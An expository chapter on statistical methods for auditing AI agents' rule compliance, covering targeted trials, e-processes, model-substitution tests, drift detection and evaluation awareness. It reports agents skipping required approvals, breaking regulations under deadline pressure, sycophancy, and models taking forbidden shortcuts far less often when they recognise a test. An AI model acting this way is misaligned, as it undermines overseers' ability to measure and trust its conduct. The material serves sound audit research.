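Random sampling is an inefficient way to find violations that happen only in particular situations. Suppose 2% of the payment agent's sessions depend on an approval rule that the user gave much earlier, and the agent skips approval in 12% of those sessions and in no others. The overall violation rate is 0.24%, so an auditor who samples 100 sessions at random has only a 21% chance of seeing a violation. Running 25 trials of that situation instead would give a 96% chance. But the 12% rate applies only to that situation, and an auditor who reported it as the rate in ordinary use would overstate the true rate by a factor of 50.

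### Where violations cluster

An agent may follow a rule it has just received and break the same rule later in the conversation. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this with 103 simulated tasks in areas such as finance, email and file management. Each task had a rule that, like the payment rule, required one action before another. In one task, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. After a long, unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file.

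The researchers ran every task with a short history and with a long one of about 6,000 tokens. In each case the final request either repeated the rule or left it out. They tested seven models, repeated each run five times, and used a program to check the tool calls and the final state of the files or accounts. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

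| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

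Shen and colleagues call the failure GHOST, short for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns". They count it only when the agent completes a task unsafely after a long history but completes it safely in a matching run where the rule is repeated. By this stricter measure, GPT-5.5's rate was 11.5%, with a 95% interval from 6.4% to 17.1%.

The same request, which asks only for the deletion, produced violations in only 1.0% of GPT-5.5's runs when it followed a short history. The main cause therefore can't be that the wording seems to drop the backup requirement. Length alone also had no effect on GPT-5.5, so an auditor who varied one factor at a time would have missed the problem. In a further test on Qwen3.5-4B, a program retrieved the old rule and added it to the final request, which cut violations from 31.1% to 4.3%. This suggests that most of the violations came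 from losing track of the rule rather than overriding it.

The rates may not carry over to the payment agent. Its approval rule would probably be in the company's standing instructions, whereas these rules came from a user in conversation. On the other hand, 6,000 tokens is a short history for a working agent.

Auditors can also look for violations that occur under pressure from other people. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing chatbot and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The two suppliers with the relevant certificate charged $5,200 or more and took at least a week to deliver, while three uncertified ones charged about $3,000 and delivered within three days. The researchers ran 25 trials for each combination of model, wording and pressure.

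With the regulation worded as a requirement and no added pressure, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When the models were also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell to 34% and Gemma 4's to 48%, although five models stayed at 100%. The expected fine was much smaller than the extra cost of a certified supplier, so some models may have treated the fine as a price for not complying.

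To test the influence of managers and peers, Okamoto and colleagues switched to a weaker wording: "The state has enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k." When a manager gave permission to use any supplier, compliance was zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% when the fine was small. News that another company had escaped an audit had a statistically significant effect on only two models. An urgent deadline was the only pressure that made every model fail. With the weaker wording and a small fine, no model complied in more than 9% of trials.

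These percentages aren't ordinary violation rates, because the weaker wording doesn't say that certification is compulsory and a tight deadline may have ruled out both certified suppliers. But the deadline effect persisted when the researchers told the models to obey all applicable laws whatever the user asked, and only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered fully. The experiment is most useful to auditors as a list of pressures to try. Tests of the payment agent should include a bookkeeper with a deadline and a manager who wants costs cut, and should state the approval rule in the company's own words.

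### Search by score

A search program can find situations that nobody has thought of. It measures how close each trial came to a violation, then alters the situation to bring the next trial closer. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers use this method on simulated aircraft and vehicles.

One of their examples is a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If the distances at some moment are h and v, the safety margin is

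max(h − 500, v − 100),

and the score for the flight is the smallest margin at any moment. A negative score means a violation. Suppose two aircraft pass 900 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically, for a score of 400. The program delays one of them slightly, and they pass at 520 and 80 feet, for a score of 20. Another small change brings them to 450 and 70 feet, for a score of −30. A simple pass/fail record would show no difference between the first two flights, so it couldn't guide the search.

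The program can also get stuck at a scenario where every small change makes the score worse. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey, always accepts a change that lowers the score and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which lets it escape. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of scenarios and combine the most dangerous ones.

Some rules about AI agents have a natural score. For the purchasing agent with a $250 daily limit, the score is the money left before the limit. For the chatbot, it is three hours minus the longest stretch without a reminder. The approval rule is harder to score because an agent either pays before approval or doesn't. An auditor can repeat each scenario and use the share of runs in which the agent pays without approval as the score. If the agent does so in 1 of 50 runs with a patient bookkeeper and 6 of 50 with a hurried one, the search should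 continue from the hurried one. Every step of the search then takes 50 times as many runs.

A search for any violation at all, which engineers call falsification, may produce a scenario so strange that no customer would ever meet it. Corso and colleagues therefore distinguish it from a search for the most likely violation, in which the score also penalises improbable events. A third task is to estimate how often violations happen. Aimed trials can do this through importance sampling, which gives each trial a weight to undo the aiming:

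estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) × vᵢ.

Here N is the number of trials, pᵢ is the probability of scenario i in real use, qᵢ is its probability in the audit, and vᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the auditor runs 500 of 1,000 trials in the situation that makes up 2% of real sessions, and sees 60 violations there and none elsewhere. Each violation has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the estimated violation rate is 60 × 0.04/1,000, or 0.24%. A random sample of the same size would contain only two or three violations.

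The auditor must know the 2% figure, which usually requires logs. Aiming trials at a known cluster measures the violation rate there precisely but gives little assurance about other situations. Even if the other 500 trials show no violations, the rate outside the chosen situation could be as high as 0.6%, which is more than the whole estimate.

### Betting against the system

An auditor running targeted trials usually wants to use earlier results to choose the next trial and decide whether to continue. E-processes allow this, unlike fixed-sample limits. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to the search for weak spots.

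The method begins with a claim, called the model's null, that an auditor can try to refute. The claim is that the system reaches a required success rate in every group of cases that makes up at least a given share of use (5% in the experiments). For a behavioural constraint, success means compliance. One group might be all sessions with an impatient bookkeeper.

The auditor starts with evidence of 1, like a gambler with one dollar, and bets before each trial that the chosen group falls short. Suppose the required compliance is 95% and the auditor bets that the true figure is 80%. After each trial, the auditor multiplies the evidence by the probability of the result at 80% compliance divided by its probability at 95%:

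- a violation multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4
- a clean trial multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84.

| Trial | Result | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.84 |
| 2 | Violation | 3.4 |
| 3 | Clean | 2.8 |
| 4 | Violation | 11.3 |
| 5 | Clean | 9.6 |
| 6 | Violation | 38 |

For a 5% risk of a false finding, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. The evidence exceeds this threshold at the sixth trial, so the auditor can stop and reject the null hypothesis for the model.

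The bet doesn't make money on average against a compliant system. If compliance is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1, and if compliance is higher, the average is below 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 to at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. This holds even if the auditor switches groups after every trial, because each new bet is fair or unfavourable whatever happened before. But the guarantee requires that the auditor choose the group and the bet before seeing the result, draw the trial at random from that group, and not discard clean trials afterwards.

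The choice of bet affects how quickly the auditor finds a problem. If the group's true compliance is 80%, evidence growing at its average rate reaches 20 after about 21 trials. At 90%, the group still falls short of 95%, but the evidence tends to shrink because clean trials together reduce it slightly more than violations increase it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test versions that adjust the bet to earlier results. Their most powerful version also spreads the initial stake over many possible starting points, since an auditor may need a while to find a weak group.

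The method also works with stricter limits. If the rule allows violations in 0.1% of sessions and the auditor bets on 1%, each violation multiplies the evidence by 10. Two violations are then enough if at most 177 clean trials come before the second.

### What a passed audit certifies

Evidence that stays below 20 doesn't show that a system complies, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second claim, the auditor's null, that within a budget of m trials, fixed in advance, the auditor's strategy will have settled on groups that fall short. Rejecting this claim means the system has passed this particular audit.

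The evidence for a pass accumulates in the same way, but only from trial m onwards. If the auditor bets on 99% compliance against the required 95%, each clean trial multiplies the evidence by 1.04 and each violation multiplies it by 0.2. A pass then takes 73 clean trials if there are no violations, and each violation adds about 39 more. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than guessing before trial m. An auditor who has found nothing by trial m − 1 might still find a weak group at trial m, and the record up to that point would be the same whether or not they did.

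The main theorem connects the two claims. A strategy is consistent if it eventually settles on groups that fall short whenever a large enough one exists. If the strategy is consistent, then as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the model's null is true, so a pass certifies that the whole system complies. With any other strategy, a pass shows only that this auditor didn't settle on a group that falls short.

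Their experiments simulated a system answering 448 science questions, with a weakness planted in chemistry, and repeated each audit 100 times. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty system. An adaptive auditor, which predicted where the system would fail and retrained after every answer, found the weakness much more often. An auditor that knew the weak group in advance needed only about 15 to 25 trials. On a real system that extracts social information from medical notes, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest accuracy, without being told what the categories were.

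The theorem is of limited use to a regulator because it assumes an unlimited budget and doesn't give the number of trials a strategy needs. A regulator could check an auditor's strength directly by planting known violations in a copy of the system and counting how many the auditor finds. When a language model writes the scenarios, as in most automated audits, the results apply to the mix of scenarios it writes. A group of scenarios that the system handles poorly may be much rarer in real use than in that mix.

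When an audit covers several rules or customer groups, the auditor can keep separate evidence for each and then combine it. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares three ways to test the claim that there are no violations. The table shows them applied to ten rules, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Method | Threshold | Evidence of 1.5 on every rule | Evidence of 250 on one rule and 0.5 on nine |
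|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 200 | 1.5 (no finding) | 250 (violation found) |
| Average | 20 | 1.5 (no finding) | 25 (violation found) |
| Product | 20 | 58 (violation found) | 0.5 (no finding) |

The product is best at detecting a slight problem with every rule, while the average and the highest value are best at detecting a serious problem with one rule. Bharti and colleagues construct a test that balances these strengths. The product requires the results for different rules to be independent, and they aren't if all ten come from the same sessions. With the highest value, the auditor also learns which rule the system broke, because that rule's own evidence passed 200. The average and the product show only that the system broke at least one of the ten.

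### Filling gaps in logs

Logs cover common situations well but unusual ones poorly. They may also come from an older version of the system that encountered different situations. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to choose extra trials that cover "audit blind spots", which are situations that the new version often encounters but the logs rarely contain.

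They measure the mismatch between the data and the new version's expected behaviour as

Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a).

Here d(s, a) is the share of the new version's steps in which it is in situation s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less. q(s, a) is the share of such steps in the combined logs and probes. Ψ is 1 when d and q are identical and grows when the data lack something the new version often does. The paper proves an upper bound on the average squared error of the audit's estimate that is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of trajectories.

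Suppose the updated payment agent will spend 20% of its steps on large invoices, but only 2% of the logged steps involve them. If we ignore differences between actions, Ψ is 0.8²/0.98 + 0.2²/0.02, or about 2.65. The auditor can run enough probes to make up a tenth of the combined data. Ψ falls to 1.72 if the probes have the same share of large invoices as the updated agent's work, and to 1.06 if they all concern large invoices.

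A probe can't consist entirely of the steps the auditor wants, because each run has to start somewhere and pass through ordinary steps on the way to a rare one. The method therefore includes flow constraints, which require the time spent in each situation to match how often runs start there or arrive from other situations. The auditor doesn't know these flows at first, so the program estimates them from the logs, runs some probes, updates its estimates and designs the next batch.

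Li and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator that uses recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset. The logs came from human drivers. The system under audit was a driving program that the researchers had trained themselves. They estimated its average penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object in scenes lasting about nine seconds. The table shows typical errors (root mean square, multiplied by 100) for four of the seven settings.

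| Logged runs | Probes | Logs only | Random probes | Probes driven by the audited system | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

Designed probes gave the smallest error in six of the seven settings. Their advantage was large with 50 probes but nearly disappeared with 200, when running the audited system worked about as well. They are therefore most useful when auditors can run only a few trials.

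It has two serious limits for an outside auditor. First, it estimates an average. A situation that makes up 0.1% of the new version's steps and is ten times rarer in the logs adds only 0.01 to Ψ, so the program gives little priority to probing it, even if every such step is a violation. Li and colleagues leave the estimation of rare bad outcomes to future work.

Second, the method assumes that the auditor knows the probability of each action the system might take in each situation. During a probe, a program acts in place of the audited system, following the auditor's plan, and the auditor uses these probabilities to reweight the outcomes to match what the system would have done. But the payment agent's auditor is still trying to find out whether the agent transfers money before approval. Someone with only black-box access would have to estimate the probabilities by running the agent repeatedly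 in each situation. The method suits a regulator who has a simulator and the system's output probabilities, and who wants to know what outcomes those probabilities will lead to.

### Extrapolating to rare violations

An auditor who sees no violations in 1,000 trials may still want to know what would happen in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, attempt such forecasts by replacing each trial's yes/no result with the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query can look safe on one attempt and still have an elicitation probability of 1%.

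The method uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test. It converts each query's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The auditor then extends the line to larger numbers of queries. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the payment agent's test scenarios each have at least a 0.1% chance of an unapproved transfer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1% chance. If p is this minimum chance, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls to two thirds again with each further tenfold increase in the number of scenarios, the worst of 10,000 would have a chance of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

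Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against real outcomes. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making it, then used between 100 and 1,000 of those requests to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Some of the remaining errors were much larger than a factor of ten, since the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

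Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's output probabilities. A black-box auditor would have to repeat each scenario many times. Repeating 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, and a scenario with a 0.1% chance of a violation would still usually show none. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half. They suggest saving effort by abandoning queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Even so, repeated sampling is practical for short simulated payments but hardly for three-hour chats.

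The upper limit from a clean sample is guaranteed if the trials are independent and representative, but it doesn't show which rates below it are likely. A forecast of this kind gives a specific estimate, but it relies on the line staying straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested this only up to a thousandfold increase, and always with new queries from the same source as the old ones. The forecast therefore doesn't cover a fraudster who studies the payment agent's refusals and rewrites the request after each one, because those requests no longer come from that source.

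## Whether test results hold in ordinary use

Even thousands of correctly run trials may not show how a system behaves in ordinary use. The trials may have used the bare model, while customers use a product built around it. The provider may serve some customers a different model, or change the system after the audit. The system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### The product and the programming interface

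Most automated tests use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests directly to a model. The public uses a website or app, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much this difference affects test results. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to the API and the website of seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They asked each question five times, in fresh browser sessions with memory features off. They submitted the API and website versions within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two couldn't explain a difference.

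Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites than through the API. All seven systems scored lower on the websites, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, although website scores were higher on some individual benchmarks. Answers were also slightly less consistent on the websites, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

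One of the benchmarks, which measures sycophancy, comes close to testing a behavioural constraint. It gives the model someone's account of a dispute and, separately, a version with right and wrong reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing regardless of who is right. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding this was 28.4 points lower on the website than through the API. An auditor who tested a rule against flattery only through the API would have badly underestimated how sycophantic the model was on the website.

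The choice of interface can change which system scores higher. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

Wang and colleagues also tried to recreate the websites' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated approximations of the companies' hidden instructions reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (Both figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap.) Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning also made little difference. An auditor therefore can't assume that copying a product's instructions into the API reproduces the product.

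Auditors can't use the 3.4-point gap to correct a violation rate, because most of the benchmarks measured whether answers were correct. Some of the gap may come from differences in model version, since the companies don't disclose which versions their websites run. The ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, so they may not match what most of the public gets.

An auditor can reasonably search for violations through the API, where trials are easier to run, and measure the violation rate in the product. If the auditor finds no violations in 3,000 API sessions and 300 product sessions, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 0.1% for the API and 1% for the product. The 1% limit applies to customers unless the auditor has separate evidence that the API and the product behave alike.

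### When a different model answers

A provider can save money by serving a cheaper version of the model it advertises, for example by storing the weights at lower precision or sending some requests to a smaller model. An auditor can look for this by comparing the service's output with text from a trusted copy of the advertised model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for the comparison. The auditor sends the same prompts to both sources and collects several replies to each. For any two replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the sources is then

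average agreement within the trusted copy + average agreement within the service − 2 × average agreement between them.

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy agree at 120 positions on average, two from the service agree at 130, and one from the copy and one from the service agree at 110. The distance is 120 + 130 − (2 × 110) = 30. The program tests whether chance could produce a distance this large by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 30 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

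In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test typically detected lower-precision or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per prompt set. Replies from 11 of the services differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. One service's replies differed from the published Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

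*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found the same problem among companies that resell access to other firms' models. It applied the test to three resellers, and the "GPT-5" sold by one of them differed statistically from the official version. The paper also warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts used. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers that offered the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in numerical precision and low-level code. Most such differences probably don't affect whether an agent waits for approval, but after a failure the auditor has to rerun the compliance trials to find out.

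Substitution is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. If a share ε of requests goes to another model, the replies follow the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the distribution of replies from the advertised model and R is the distribution from the substitute. Zhang and colleagues estimate ε by asking for random digits. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own habits, so some strings of digits are unusual for the advertised model but common for another. If 2% of the advertised model's replies look unusual, 62% of the substitute's do, and 14% of the replies from the service do, then

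ε = (0.14 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02) = 0.20.

The formula has the same structure as the correction for an imperfect judge, with unusual replies in place of flagged sessions.

Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, extend this to an auditor who watches replies arrive and wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Their method keeps a separate e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier, for every candidate value of ε, such as 0%, 5% and 10%. For each candidate, it works as follows:

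1. Before seeing the next reply, the program fixes a scoring rule that gives high scores to replies that would be surprising if the candidate were true.
2. It simulates ten replies by mixing outputs from the two models in the candidate's proportions.
3. It divides the real reply's score by the average score of all eleven replies.
4. It multiplies the evidence against the candidate by the result.

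If the real reply scores 3 and the eleven replies average 1, the evidence triples. The program rules the candidate out when the evidence reaches 10, and the chance that it ever rules out the true value is at most 10%. A bad scoring rule makes the audit slower but doesn't raise that limit, because if the candidate is true, the real reply is one of eleven drawn in the same way, and its expected share of the total score is one eleventh.

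Cortinovis and colleagues tested the method on real replies from two sizes of the Qwen3 model, mixed in known proportions. When 10% of replies came from the smaller model, the method wrongly excluded that share in fewer than 10% of 200 repetitions, even though the program checked after each of 300 replies. A fixed-sample interval based on Zhang and colleagues' approach exceeded that error rate under the same continuous checking. The experiment didn't involve a live provider, and the method needs samples from both the advertised model and the suspected substitute.

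An estimate based on random digits also applies only to requests for random digits. If a provider routes requests by difficulty, as it may, invoices could go to a different model far more or less often than those requests do. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with ordinary prompts.

A substitute model can account for most violations even if it handles only a small share of requests. If the payment agent's usual model skips approval in 0.1% of sessions, the substitute does so in 5%, and 10% of sessions go to the substitute, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. A random sample of real sessions would include the substitute's sessions in proportion, so routing is mainly a concern for auditors who test through an API, or whose test accounts may receive a different model from ordinary customers.

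### Changes after the audit

An auditor can find out whether conduct has shifted since the audit without repeating all of it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for this that needs only black-box access. The auditor gives the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores each response between 0 and 1, for example by how toxic it is. A small neural network learns from earlier scores to tell the versions apart. Its output φ is a number between −0.5 and 0.5, high for scores typical of the old version and low for scores typical of the new one. After each new pair of scores, b from the old version and b′ from the new, the evidence of a shift is multiplied by

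(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

ε is a tolerance for small changes, separate from the routing share above. If behaviour hasn't changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. If behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1. The evidence is therefore an e-process, so the auditor can stop and report a shift when the evidence reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

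For the payment rule, suppose the tolerance is zero and φ is 0.2 for a clean session and −0.2 for a violation. A prompt multiplies the evidence by 1.4 if only the new version breaks the rule, and by 0.6 if only the old version does. If both versions behave alike, the evidence doesn't change. If the violation rate has risen from 1% to 5%, evidence growing at its average rate reaches 20 after about 250 prompts. If the rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, reaching 20 takes about 2,600 prompts.

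Richter and colleagues tried the method on versions of three models whose safety training they had removed to different degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, it caught almost 80% of even the smallest changes and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. They also retrained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, and all five versions became more toxic. The worst, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version trained specifically to refuse less. An update can therefore change a model's behaviour in areas the developer didn't intend to change.

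The test needs a good scoring method. Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as misconduct that appears only after a particular trigger. The auditor also needs the old version's responses, and the company may have withdrawn that version by then. The auditor can guard against this by saving a large set of prompts and scored responses at the time of the original audit.

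A system's behaviour can change even if its model doesn't. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot that looked up its answers in a store of 84,000 documents and handled 12,000 queries a day. Over six weeks, its owner rebuilt the document store three times. The share of answers containing invented information rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on the same 500 questions, or from about 16 answers to about 35. Treating the two rounds as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 percentage points for the increase, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The owner's documentation still described the system as it had been at launch. The owner had also edited the chatbot's instruction template three times in eight weeks without a compliance review.

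Paul and Nandy detect such changes by comparing a hash of the current document store with one taken at the last assessment. This caught the first rebuild, but it requires access to the company's systems. An outsider can't see a rebuild happen, but can rerun a fixed set of trials on a schedule, keeping the set private so that nobody can tune the system to it. The schedule determines how long a violation can go unnoticed. With monthly trials, if a chatbot stops showing its three-hour reminder the day after a check, the violation could go undetected for nearly a month.

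### How often systems recognise a test

Test recognition is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it by showing 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

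These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and did not measure whether recognition changes behaviour. A system that recognises a test might follow a rule more carefully, or break it more freely because a simulation has no real consequences.

Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI released the model in September 2026. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned, as Transformer reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that an absence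 of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

Anthropic examined readouts of its models' internal activity during simulated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readouts linked a concrete choice by the model to a belief that it was being tested, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because if the belief made the model more careful, its violation rate in ordinary use could be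 far above the measured rate, but if the belief only affected the wording of replies, the measured rate could be accurate.

Research on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. An auditor therefore can't infer a change in behaviour from a high recognition rate, and has to measure any change directly.

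### Paired trials

The most direct measurement is a paired trial, in which the auditor runs two versions of a task that differ only in how much they look like a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes such a trial, using a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. One version began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

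If that difference is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its violations by a factor of about five. But peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from one task and one added line, which peralice chose because it seemed the most revealing. A line about measuring behaviour might also work as a reminder to behave well, whether or not the model identifies the situation as a test. An auditor could separate these explanations with a third version whose extra line reminds the agent of the company's rules without mentioning a test.

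Paired trials work best when violations are common. The table shows how many trials of each version an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Violation rate in the ordinary version | Violation rate in the test-like version | Trials needed of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 7% | 34 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 3% | 1% | 768 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | About 7,800 |

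Finding no difference is only limited evidence that the results hold in ordinary use, because the system may have recognised both versions as tests. The auditor can check this by mixing the audit transcripts with real ones and asking a model to sort them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting a detectability score of this kind with the results of every safety test. If the model can't tell the ordinary version from real use, and the system behaves the same in both versions, the auditor can reasonably apply the results to real use.

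### Tests that resemble ordinary use

Auditors can also make a test harder to recognise by using accounts they haven't told the company about. The company then can't prepare for the audit, and nothing in the account marks its owner as an auditor. Wang and colleagues opened new anonymous accounts for their comparison, spread the trials among them, and sent no more than 150 questions every three hours. But an unannounced account protects only against special treatment by the company. The system can still recognise a test from the messages, so the auditor should write them as an ordinary user would, such as a hurried bookkeeper or a bored teenager.

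The auditor can keep the sampling plan secret during testing and still follow Kaur's advice to register it publicly beforehand. To do this, the auditor publishes only a hash of the plan at the start and releases the plan itself afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the auditor didn't change it.

Auditors can also build tests from real traffic. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed a simple version that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. The model's entire input then comes from ordinary use. Lim and Neo's continuation audits extend this by continuing the conversation for several exchanges.

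Real conversations still carry traces of the model that first took part in them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that models of every family rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference persisted when the researchers replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. They advise testing a model with conversations from its own family. An auditor who has the product's own logs largely avoids the problem, because the same system, or an earlier version of it, wrote the replies in them.

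Logs offer the strongest protection against a system recognising that it is being tested, because they record sessions that were not tests. An auditor still needs tests because logs contain few examples of rare situations, but can compare the two on common situations. If the payment agent skips approval in 1% of logged sessions with a hurried bookkeeper but in none of 1,000 simulated ones, the simulation is missing something that affects the agent's behaviour, and its results for rare situations are less trustworthy.

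### The diesel-emissions precedent

Car regulators faced this problem before AI auditors did. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary US roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in standard laboratory tests. A BMW in the same project mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so hills and traffic probably did not cause the Volkswagens' excess emissions. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the laboratory test and reduced the emissions controls at other times. The European Union has since added a road test to its approval procedure.

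The researchers found the discrepancy without seeing any source code. Their road measurements couldn't show its cause, but they gave regulators a specific question to ask the company. A discrepancy between an AI system's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use would be similar evidence, though with more possible explanations. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, whereas a language model might learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. The discrepancy wouldn't show whether the system also has a hidden objective.

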